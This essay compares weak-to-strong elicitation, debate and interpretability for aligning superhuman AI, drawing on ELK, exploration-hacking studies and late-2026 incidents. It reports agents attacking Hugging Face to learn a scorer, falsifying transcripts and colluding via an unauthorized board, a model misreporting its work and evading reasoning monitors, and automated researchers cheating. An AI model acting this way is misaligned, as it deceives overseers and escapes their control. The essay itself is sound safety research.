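The report on eliciting latent knowledge by Christiano and colleagues, which introduced the guarded diamond, does not estimate how likely each world is. It looks for a training strategy that works in all of them. The researchers test ideas through a game between a "builder" and a "breaker":

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a possible situation in which it might fail, including how the model and the human labellers reason.
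3. The builder describes the honest model that training should produce in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a dishonest model that would do equally well in training.
5. The builder can argue that this situation is implausible. If the argument fails, the builder has to find a new strategy.

To win, the breaker has to show that the model would give a clearly wrong answer to a simple question it understands, even though it knows the right answer.

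Easy-to-hard training fails this test because of the human simulator. Debate also fails, even if every debate goes perfectly. Suppose debate lets people learn anything that a faster and more thorough version of science could discover. Training may still find some facts with far fewer resources than any process people can follow. With similar resources, even people with the best assistance might then learn less than the model did. A model that simulates these well-informed people would perform perfectly in training but miss a theft that depends on a fact about transistors they never learned. Christiano and colleagues compare this with protein folding, where training a model that explains why a protein folds as it does may take far more resources than training one that only predicts its shape.

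The standard is strict for practical reasons. Its proponents fear that a method that works on human-level AI will fail soon afterwards, before anyone can replace it, and they find it faster to improve ideas on simplified cases than to wait for experiments. However, a strategy that fails in one imagined case gets no credit for working in the rest. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that every strategy considered so far fails in some case, and that such cases "may or may not come up in practice".

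The worst-case standard therefore gives no basis for ranking elicitation against debate. A single scale of difficulty is also flawed, because it combines facts that can vary separately. A model could be honest but far more capable than its judges, or dishonest and only slightly more capable. Four separate questions are a better guide to which approach would help.

### Does the model cooperate?

Reward hacking and scheming can look identical in a single test, but better grading should affect them differently. If developers close a loophole, a reward hacker no longer has a reason to use it, whereas a schemer can behave well until it finds a chance to misbehave where nobody is checking.

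Elicitation benefits most from a cooperative model, because developers rely on the model to extend the lesson beyond the labelled examples. Training cannot correct a strategic model that matches every label and waits for the leap of faith that Leike describes, because training changes a model only in response to the examples in the training data.

A strategic model might also hide its abilities during training through exploration hacking, which also threatens the safety case for debate. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to underperform in selected areas and found that these models could resist reinforcement learning there while still doing well on related tasks. This shows that training can fail to elicit an ability, but not that models would learn to resist without the fine-tuning.

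There is less evidence about whether weak labels would bring out a strategic model's abilities. A weak supervisor also cannot distinguish a strategic model that stops at its teacher's level from a model that can do no better, because both have a PGR of zero.

Debate relies less on good faith, because each debater gains by exposing the other. But it requires the two copies to compete, and if both prefer to protect a shared secret, the judge may never hear the decisive objection. A commenter on Radhakrishnan's post nevertheless expects some forms of scalable oversight to pass tests in which one team builds models to defeat them, and expects every weak-to-strong method to fail. On this view, oversight is the more reliable response to a model that cheats only when it thinks nobody can evaluate its work.

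Interpretability has the most to add here because it does not have to rely on the model's answers being honest. The case for it is mainly theoretical, though. The tests on trained lies showed that current detectors lose much of their accuracy when the dishonesty comes from training, and a model at level 7 of Martin's scale would change its internal processes to avoid them.

### How far is the model beyond its judges?

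In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike roughly estimates the gap these methods need to cover. He measures it in effective pretraining compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as extra computing power. His target is a model less than about four orders of magnitude beyond human level, or up to about 10,000 times as much effective compute. He puts superintelligence at more than ten orders of magnitude beyond human level and does not expect the same methods to align it directly. The plan is to align a superhuman research system and have it work on that problem.

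He divides the four orders of magnitude as follows:

| Source of help | Orders of magnitude covered |
|---|---|
| Simple weak-to-strong training | 1 |
| Checking an answer is easier than producing it | 1–2 |
| Debate, other scalable oversight or other techniques | 1–2 (the remainder) |

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, gives some support to the middle row. In that work, the gap between how well workers could write answers and how well they could judge them corresponded to roughly a 100- to 1,000-fold difference in pretraining compute.

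Leike calls the total a "rough educated guess" with a wide margin of error, and he considers pretraining compute a poor measure of capability. Models also have uneven skills. GPT-4 could beat anyone at trivia but lost to most educated people at arithmetic. A model that outperforms human researchers at every relevant task will probably be far ahead at some of them, so the real gap could exceed four orders of magnitude.

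The sum also assumes the gains add up, which nobody has tested. A PGR does not convert into orders of magnitude, and the low scores for reward modelling in the original weak-to-strong experiments make even the first row uncertain. Those experiments covered a gap of about seven orders of magnitude but started from a very weak teacher, so they provide little evidence about a gap that starts at human level.

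The estimate still helps separate cases. When a model is only slightly ahead, people can often recognize a good answer that they could not have produced. Leike says he probably would not have thought of weak-to-strong training himself, but when Collin Burns proposed it, the team quickly saw that it was worth pursuing. Debate also helps people judge answers whose flaws a critic can point out, although its success rate falls as the model gets further ahead. Elicitation has the most to offer for answers that a judge could not evaluate through any short exchange.

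In the example of the million lines of code, a critic could show the judge a function that deletes the wrong file. But whether the whole program serves the user's interests may depend on thousands of small choices, none of which is decisive on its own. If the model already has good overall judgement, training it to report that judgement could be more useful than a debate.

A large gap also causes problems for interpretability, because researchers have to recognize what they find, even though they do not have to check the answer. Christiano and colleagues consider a model whose internal picture of the world contains nothing that corresponds to a "diamond" or a "robber". Its activations would contain the information about the theft in a form that a person could not read.

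The gap also depends on the subject. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written on automating alignment research, distinguishes work that people can test by experiment or formal proof from conceptual work, which they evaluate mainly by thinking about it. He is fairly optimistic about evaluating experimental work, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Judges could therefore be able to evaluate a model's comparison of two training methods but not the same model's argument that a research strategy is mistaken.

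### Is truth a salient feature inside the model?

Elicitation needs a cooperative model, and the truth must also be easier for training to find than the alternatives. The second condition probably held in the main tests of internal coherence maximization, but not for the public figures' statements, where most methods followed political leaning. No bad intent was involved there, so a developer could elicit the wrong thing even from a fully cooperative model.

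This condition is likely to hold for questions with a definite answer that the model has already worked out, such as whether a proof contains an error. It is less likely to hold for questions on which a widely shared human belief is wrong, even though a developer would especially want help with those.

Debate does not require a single direction in the model's activations to represent truth, because a critic only has to find a flaw and show it. Training can make the critic better at finding flaws, so debate may help even when the model has not yet worked out the answer. Elicitation cannot help in that case because it only draws out what the model already knows. A popular mistake causes trouble for debate if the judge shares it, but the critic can at least argue against it.

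Like elicitation, probes depend on the model's representations, but researchers can choose what a supervised probe learns. A probe trained on true labels did much better than the unsupervised methods on the mixture of mathematics and political opinions. If labels are available for a closely related subject, a probe may recover truth that is present but not salient.

### How much time remains?

Carlsmith worries that AI systems may greatly speed up work on more capable AI while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and few. Even a system that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts would not be enough if developers had too little time to use it or gave it too little computing power.

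Short timelines favour methods that developers can add to existing training, such as weak-to-strong training and the honesty training that Wang and colleagues tested. Simple probes also suit short timelines because they take little compute to run. Debate is further from routine use because it slows training and needs safeguards against misleading critics. Tools that could explain a model's full reasoning are even further from routine use.

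When timelines are short, elicitation may be the easiest approach to apply but also the hardest to justify. The developer has less time to check it against answers that arrive months later, so they have to trust the method sooner.

If developers have more time, they may need the methods in a different order. Radhakrishnan expects that they will eventually have to rely on generalization from easier problems to harder ones, but probably only after AI has transformed society and done much of the safety research. Until then, he would rely on good behaviour carrying over from subjects that are equally hard but easier to grade. If he is right, easy-to-hard training matters more for a later stage than for the first systems that do alignment research.

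### Combining the conditions

The table compares the approaches in seven situations. The entries are judgements based on the arguments and experiments described so far.

| Situation | Generalization-based elicitation | Debate | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or automatic tests can check the answers | Adds little | Adds little | Useful as an extra check |
| Cooperative model, and a critic can show flaws to the judge | Cheap second opinion | Most useful | Modest help |
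| Cooperative model, truth is salient, but no short argument settles the question | Most useful | Limited | Can help confirm that truth is salient |
| Cooperative model, but a popular mistake is more salient than the truth | Likely to fail silently | Helps if the judge will accept the correction | Helps if the truth is still readable |
| Model hacks its reward | May copy the grader's blind spots | Helps while the judge resists persuasion | Can help reveal the motive |
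| Scheming model, slightly beyond its judges | Unreliable | Useful if the copies really compete | Most useful addition |
| Scheming model, far beyond its judges | Probably fails | Probably fails | Best remaining hope, but may fail |

Ordinary training is enough in the top row. If an automatic test reliably detects faulty code, developers can reward the model when its code passes, and a weaker judge would only add errors. Ordinary training may also be enough for much of the everyday behaviour that people can evaluate directly.

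All three approaches may fail in the bottom row, especially if the model uses concepts that people lack or has learned to hide from the available tools. *How difficult is AI alignment?*, a later article on Martin's scale, adds that verifying whether a model is aligned becomes harder at the higher levels. If all three failed, developers would need containment, a slower pace or a new theory.

All three approaches could also fail with a cooperative model if it has learned a popular mistake that its judges share and its activations represent the mistake more strongly than the truth. Elicitation would then return the mistake, the judges would reject the critic's objection, and a probe trained on the judges' labels would learn to detect what they believe instead of what is true.

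### Evidence from late 2026

Events in the second half of 2026 are mainly relevant to whether models cooperate. The most detailed account is of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. These were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in the test, and many had received tasks that mistakes in the test had made impossible. They were looking for a general way to get a passing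 score, and they seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

This motive fits reward hacking. The agents were trying to pass the test, and the investigators' main findings include no plan that continued beyond it. But a schemer might use the same methods. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small in scale.

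Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. This shows that copies of current models can cooperate against a grader even at some risk to themselves. That is a concern for debate, which relies on copies of a model working against each other. The comparison is imperfect, because these agents shared an aim, while debaters have opposite rewards.

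Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Some messages and activity were missing from the data. To analyse it, they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The written reasoning was still clear enough to reveal motives, so in this case they did not need to read activations.

In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents from both companies took unauthorized actions online during a British evaluation. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it described its own actions inaccurately,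 and it tended to go beyond its authorized task without asking.

Encouragingly, ordinary tests caught these faults before release. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI would keep the same base model, look for the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. That should work where graders can compare a model's report with what it did, but where they can't, it could reward reports that merely look complete.

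The next release gives some reason for this concern. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after resuming training with internet access cut off. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

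Mowshowitz argues that similar scores from such a model mean developers are losing ground, because they learn less from the tests than before. This inference is reasonable, but being able to evade a monitor when a test calls for it is different from wanting to. If written reasoning becomes less reliable, interpretability will become more valuable.

A public comparison gives a more favourable picture of reward hacking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security company that says it pays for these tests itself:

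| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Such large differences suggest that greater capability does not inevitably lead to reward hacking, and that developers can reduce it, at least where they can test for it. But the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from 25 scenarios, and this model is unusually good at recognizing tests. The results also do not measure scheming, since a schemer that recognized the test would have a strong reason to score close to zero.

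OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released at that level, which suggests that the time available may be short. OpenAI has also said that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. These statements are about the models' abilities and the safeguards, so they do not establish whether any model is scheming.

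Outsiders have had limited ways to check such assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's review of Anthropic's August assessment. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. METR expects the terms of future reviews to be different.

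Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) relays an Axios report in which at least 24 sources said that researchers could not control the most advanced models. One researcher predicted that models smarter than their makers would be able to trick them. The sources know these systems well, but this prediction is not a finding about present models.

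The late-2026 evidence best fits the table's reward-hacking row, at least for agents working on long, scored tasks. This weakens the case for relying on elicitation alone, because an agent that studies its grader is likely to learn where the grader's labels are wrong. It does not rule out elicitation for narrower uses, such as a model that answers questions with no score to pursue.

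## Where would extra research effort achieve most?

The value of extra effort on a programme depends on the conditions developers are likely to face, how many people already work on it, how quickly they can learn from experiments, and whether those experiments measure the right thing.

### People and money

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of work from December 2024 to November 2025, estimates how many full-time-equivalent researchers work in each area. The table gives the entries closest to the three programmes, with the number of papers and posts the review lists under each.

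| Entry | Programme | Researchers | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Elicitation | 2–20 | 4 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Elicitation and interpretability | 20–40 | 9 |
| Debate | Debate | No estimate | 6 |
| Asymptotic guarantees (proofs that a method works if it has enough resources) | Theory, partly for debate | 5–10 | 4 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Interpretability | 10–50 | 11 |
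| Pragmatic interpretability (simple tools for practical safety problems) | Interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Sparse coding (including sparse autoencoders) | Interpretability | 50–100 | 44 |
| Reverse engineering | Interpretability | 100–200 | 33 |

These rows cannot be added up, because the same people and papers can appear under several entries. One of the four outputs under weak-to-strong generalization combines it with debate, and another is the study of oversight games by Engels and colleagues. The entry on latent knowledge includes a software package for contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised elicitation method. The debate safety case appears under both debate and asymptotic guarantees. Easy-to-hard training and unsupervised elicitation have no entries of their own.

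The estimates are also rough. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so they could have missed unpublished work inside companies. The survey ended before most of the 2026 experiments on elicitation.

Interpretability is still the larger field anywhere within these ranges. The gap would be smallest, at 100 people to 60, if elicitation had 20 people on weak-to-strong training and another 40 on latent knowledge, and everyone in interpretability were already among the 100 doing reverse engineering. At the other extreme, the four interpretability rows would have about 400 people and elicitation would have two. The size of the debate programme is unknown, though its short list of outputs suggests it is small.

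There is less information about money. The review names funders but does not total their spending. It lists AI companies and EleutherAI's funders for weak-to-strong training, Google and others for debate, and "everyone, roughly" for sparse coding. Headcounts are a poor substitute for budgets because they leave out computing power, a large part of the cost of training debaters.

A simple model shows how much crowding could matter. If every doubling of a programme's staff adds the same amount of progress, total progress is k × ln(n), where n is the number of researchers and k measures how much the programme gains from growth. One more researcher adds about k/n. If elicitation has 10 researchers and interpretability has 200, interpretability's k would have to be 20 times elicitation's for one more researcher to achieve as much there.

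This model favours small programmes, perhaps too much. A field may be small because researchers have found its open problems unpromising. Newcomers to a very small field may also struggle to find a supervisor. Interpretability contains many separate problems, and some of them may have as few people working on them as elicitation does. The headcounts are a reason to look for neglected experiments in elicitation and debate, but they do not show that such experiments exist.

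### What makes progress fast

Researchers learn quickly when experiments take little compute, they can rank results by a single score, and anyone can use the data. Weak-to-strong training has all of these advantages. A researcher can train a small student model on a public dataset, calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR), and try another idea the same day.

Research on debate is slower because the model has to train for many rounds against a judge, and the result depends on details such as word limits. The main comparison by Kenton and colleagues rested on only eight training runs. Studies with human judges are slower still, because researchers have to recruit new people for each one. But some of the theoretical work needs little computing power. UK AISI describes most of its open questions as modular, meaning a specialist can work on one without waiting for the others or mastering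 the whole safety case for debate.

Some interpretability work, such as fitting a probe, takes little time. Comparing a probe with an activation decoder takes more, because the researcher has to choose a task that suits both. The set of 56 models with planted behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues built makes such comparisons easier, because researchers can test different tools on the same models and count how often an investigator succeeds.

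The length of a trial can matter more than the number of researchers. Five teams that each run one half-hour trial at a time can complete 150 trials in 15 hours. If the fault being studied appears only after an AI agent has worked for three days, the same 150 trials take 90 days.

### When the score improves but the task does not

Fast feedback may also lead researchers to choose problems because they are convenient. UK AISI argues that which research is most useful depends on what others are doing, and that this is hard to judge from inside one project. Researchers therefore tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter more to the overall research effort.

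Elicitation is especially vulnerable to this problem. Its usual datasets have known answers, and in most of them truth is the feature the model represents most strongly. A researcher could spend a year raising the PGR on such datasets and produce a method that works only under those conditions.

Canavan and colleagues therefore want future work on unsupervised elicitation to prioritize their three challenges: salient features other than truth, unbalanced training sets, and questions with no factual answer. Their recommendation suggests that another small improvement on the original datasets is worth little. It concerns which elicitation work to do, and does not imply that elicitation deserves more people than debate or interpretability.

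A convenient score is still better than no score, because without one researchers may disagree for years about whether a method has improved. The practical question is how to make the score harder to raise without solving the real problem. A recent study of automated research provides some evidence.

### Handing the search to AI agents

Wen and colleagues describe human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment because there are far too few of them to pursue all the promising directions. If agents can do part of the work, the bottleneck shifts to something else. In their April study, agents achieved a much higher performance gap recovered (PGR) in weak-to-strong training than two people had.

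Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), applied the idea to ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The targets were small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

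1. Other agents first wrote a survey of the published methods, which all five could read.
2. Each agent chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
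5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for that fault, and disqualified it if its general abilities had clearly declined.
6. The agents shared their results and tried again.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap that the method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. These scores resemble the PGR but are not comparable to it, because their ceiling is a perfect result.

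The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores), so an agent could not score well by mastering one test and ignoring the others. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it makes no progress on the third, the geometric mean is zero.

#### Results

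According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced almost all the faults in simulated conversations run by the automated tester Petri. Beating an untrained model is a low standard, but doing so for all ten faults is good evidence that the agents did more than fit their tests.

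The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic compares 85% for the agents with 20% for people, but the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. It also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put the latter at roughly 60–70%.

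People had up to eight hours to devise a method and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of three points, the top one would seem about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the contest as a direct comparison.

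In a more informative test, 30 new runs started from a human idea and 30 others chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that one more idea from an experienced researcher adds little once agents can read the literature and test their own ideas. It does not mean that human ideas are useless, because both groups could read the same survey of human research.

The lower cost of agents strengthens the case for using them. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors, and one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

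#### Limits

A second version of the same study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. That title fits the evidence better, because every fault already had benchmarks. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly for that reason, and contrast them with scalable oversight and the elicitation of latent knowledge, which are hard to score. Their results therefore provide little direct evidence about how well agents could advance the three programmes compared here.

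They measured general ability only through college-level knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, so they could have missed damage to other abilities. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model might go through afterwards.

In a separate trial on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect result, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had optimized for the same kind of Petri audit used for the comparison, so the 65% may overstate how close the model came to the released version in other respects.

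After the runs, monitors confirmed that agents had also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping random variation would raise its score. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent could look for weaknesses in the scoring itself.

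### The shortage of good tests

Chen and colleagues also tried giving the agents only one benchmark to improve on, and the resulting method did not generalize. Human research ideas made little difference in their experiments, but the choice of benchmarks determined whether a high score was meaningful. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the most promising ones.

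If this pattern holds for elicitation, a researcher who builds a dataset in which a popular mistake is more salient than the truth may achieve more than one who invents another training method. Agents could then try hundreds of methods on the dataset. The evidence is indirect, since the study covered other problems and the single-benchmark test was a small part of the study.

UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a set of research priorities for outside researchers, lists several missing tests:

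- *Obfuscated arguments.* A set of debate questions on which a dishonest system could hide its error from an honest opponent.
- *Missing information.* Tasks in which the judge does not see everything that the agent did, as a stand-in for human limitations.
- *Problems that do not get easier with scale.* Realistic alignment problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse.
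- *Research advice.* A test of how well a reward model can judge advice that has no uniquely correct answer.

UK AISI wants evidence that scores on the test of research advice do not simply rise with general progress in AI, because otherwise almost any research programme would look successful. Suppose a new method scores 70% and last year's method scored 60%. If this year's models score 69% without any special method, the new method contributed only one point of the ten-point gain.

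Designing tests is also difficult, because researchers have to judge whether hidden answers and planted faults resemble the real problem, and that judgement is hard to check.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that if developers hand such work to agents, the agents might produce research and an overall safety assessment that look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if no agent was scheming. It would be worse than a visible failure to find a solution, because the developers would go ahead believing they had succeeded.

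Agents might still help with parts of test design. Chen and colleagues suggest giving a system a few transcripts of a newly discovered fault and having it build a realistic test that brings out the same behaviour. They also suggest training a model to predict which faults the next generation of AI systems will have, using earlier generations as examples. With either idea, people would need to confirm that the resulting tests measure something important.

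### Published priorities

The organizations that fund or carry out this research do not agree on an order. Some of the disagreement comes from different goals.

UK AISI made debate and other forms of scalable oversight its initial focus, with the aim of training honest systems. It gives three reasons for starting with honesty:

- Many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and people could ask an honest system whether a plan might cause harm.
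- Honest systems could help with the rest of alignment research without secretly sabotaging it.
- Honesty is easier to define than most other goals, and people can sometimes verify it.

Debate also suits UK AISI's method of dividing a safety case into separate problems and paying specialists in fields such as complexity theory and game theory to work on them. The institute estimated in 2025 that there were enough existing problems for ten times as many alignment theorists. It considers interpretability a popular way to understand whether training has worked, but doubts that interpretability will scale to advanced models. Its own plan was also far from complete, and the institute said that theory did not yet predict that debate training would produce approximately honest models.

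Google DeepMind also gives oversight high priority. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two lines of defence against a misaligned model. Developers first try to build an aligned model through robust training and "amplified oversight", the paper's term for scalable oversight. They then use monitoring and access restrictions to limit the harm if this fails. Interpretability supports both lines. The plan favours methods that fit into current training, because DeepMind wants to be able to act quickly if powerful AI arrives soon.

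Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the strongest case for interpretability in a 2025 essay. He argued that many risks are hard to rule out because nobody understands how models reach their decisions, and that models might become very powerful before researchers can understand them. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. His argument is that the work is urgent and important, but it does not show that an extra researcher would make faster progress in interpretability than in a smaller field.

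Anthropic's list of recommended research directions, also from 2025, is broader than Amodei's essay. It places weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard generalization under scalable oversight, alongside methods in which AI systems help supervise other AI systems. It lists research on models' internal reasoning separately.

These statements do not show how much each organization spends on each kind of research. The *Shallow review* lists Google DeepMind as a funder of several kinds of interpretability, even though DeepMind's plan gives interpretability a supporting role. It also lists UK AISI as a funder of lie detection. Organizations may reasonably pay for work outside their main strategy, in case that strategy fails or because a good team is available.

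A company may also not deliver the resources it promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which ran the original weak-to-strong experiments. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he left in May 2024 that it had been struggling to get computing power. Each programme's staff and computing power over several years would be a better guide to priorities, but companies rarely publish either.

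### Doubts about all three

Some critics expect all three programmes to fail for superintelligent systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out objections in 2022 that apply to each of them:

- A system that learns perfectly from people's ratings also learns their systematic errors, as the human simulator does.
- Sufficiently intelligent systems that can reason about each other may cooperate when people want them to compete, which would defeat debate.
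- Training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly rewards bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Interpretability could therefore lose its value when developers use it in training.

He also objected, more generally, that researchers can learn from failures while systems are weak, but the methods have to work the first time a system is powerful enough to kill everyone.

Rohin Shah, who leads the DeepMind team behind the 2025 plan, is more optimistic. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he accepted that some risk remains when AI becomes able to take over. But he expects to notice problems in advance, because researchers can already work on interpretability and on overseeing superhuman systems, and can improve their methods step by step. Wiblin objected that success in aligning current models is not strong evidence about superhuman ones.

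Shah's reply answers part of the general objection. Researchers can find and fix reward hacking in today's models, and models already outperform people on some tasks, so researchers could try these methods before the first dangerous system exists. The reply is weaker against a scheming model that waits for a real opportunity to take over.

Leike's more modest target, a research system that would help align its successors, avoids part of the problem. But even if the system were honest, undetected errors in its research could still make the plan fail.

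The objection about human errors also has a partial reply. A commenter on UK AISI's research agenda, who did not expect debate to work, pointed out that almost any human error looks systematic if described in enough detail. A co-author replied that one could assume people are wrong about some small, unknown share of questions. The debate would then have to detect whether errors in that share could reverse the conclusion, and report uncertainty if they could.

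As a simplified case, suppose a conclusion depends on the majority of 100 human judgements, up to three of which may be wrong. A 60 to 40 result would stand, since changing three judgements would leave it at 57 to 43, but a 51 to 49 result could be reversed. The method still requires knowing roughly how often people are wrong, but not which judgements are wrong.

The same commenter thought many of the problems on UK AISI's list would be worth solving even if debate failed. One example is preventing exploration hacking, which also threatens elicitation. A funder who doubts all three programmes could prioritize such shared problems, or support work outside the three, such as new theory or ways to slow development.

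## How does the ranking depend on the assumptions?

Developers could use methods from several programmes together, so the value of funding one programme depends partly on progress in the others. Two methods are *substitutes* if progress on one lowers the value of progress on the other, and *complements* if it raises that value. For example, a developer with a nearly perfect debate system would have little use for weak-to-strong training. A reliable lie detector, however, would greatly help a developer who trains on weak labels and cannot tell whether the training worked.

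In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike says that either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly. In practice he expects developers to combine them. His main suggestions are:

- *Debate verdicts as labels.* People judge a sample of debates, and developers use weak-to-strong training to teach their strongest model to extend those verdicts to new debates.
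- *Generalization where oversight is unavailable.* Developers supervise the model directly where they can. They rely on generalization where checking an answer is as hard as producing it, where conditions change after deployment, or where labels are very scarce.
- *One method validating another.* Developers train a model with scalable oversight, then score it with a reward model that learned from human labels through weak-to-strong training. They can also use such a reward model for the training and let people look for faults with the trained model's help.

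Using debate verdicts as labels would save a lot of human time, but the model trained on those verdicts then becomes the reward model, and other models will be trained to score well on it. Leike wrote that his team had not yet studied how well a reward model made this way holds up under that optimization. Relying on generalization where oversight is unavailable requires the leap of faith he dislikes. Validation requires less trust, because a disagreement between two methods only has to prompt an investigation.

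Ansh Radhakrishnan proposes a simpler mixture. A person asks the model to criticize two answers, then chooses between them and records how confident they are in the choice. Developers then train only on the confident choices, or on all of them with a confidence loss. He also explains why researchers had mostly not combined the two approaches. Weak-to-strong experiments are most interesting when the teacher is much weaker than the student, but at the time, models that weak could not follow instructions, which a judge has to do.

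### What happened when researchers combined them

An early test ran into this limit. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a chat model with 1.8 billion parameters to label answers to science questions, then trained a 7-billion-parameter student on the labels. In one version, an untrained copy of the larger model first gave the smaller model background knowledge about each question.

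| | Teacher alone | Teacher with background knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy | 67.6% | 74.9% |
| Student's accuracy | 82.6% | 84.8% |

The help made the teacher 7.3 points more accurate but the student only 2.2 points more accurate, so the student's lead over its teacher shrank from 15.0 points to 9.9. Each method added less when the other was present, so here they were partial substitutes, although using both still gave the best result. The student may also have been near its own ceiling. In a separate test with GPT-2 models, pooling 17 small teachers raised their accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%. A medium-sized student gained about two points from this, and the largest student gained nothing.

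Debate did not help in this study. After three rounds, accuracy was slightly lower than without debate, at 66.7% for the teacher and 82.2% for the student. In one example, the teacher correctly rejected "hydrogen" as the subject of organic chemistry when asked directly, but accepted it after reading the arguments. Sang and colleagues suspect that the long transcripts confused such a small model.

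*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) had more success with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student. The method works as follows:

1. Two copies of the larger model argue for opposite answers over three turns.
2. Four copies of the smaller model train on true labels, each reading a different debate about every question.
3. The four teachers label new questions, again with the help of debates, and the method averages their predictions.
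4. The larger model trains on the averaged labels.

The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with the PGR in brackets.

| Task | Teacher without debate | Student, confidence loss | Student, debate method | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0 | 91.4 (0.41) | 92.6 (0.76) | 93.4 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 86.0 | 88.2 (0.56) | 88.7 (0.69) | 89.9 |
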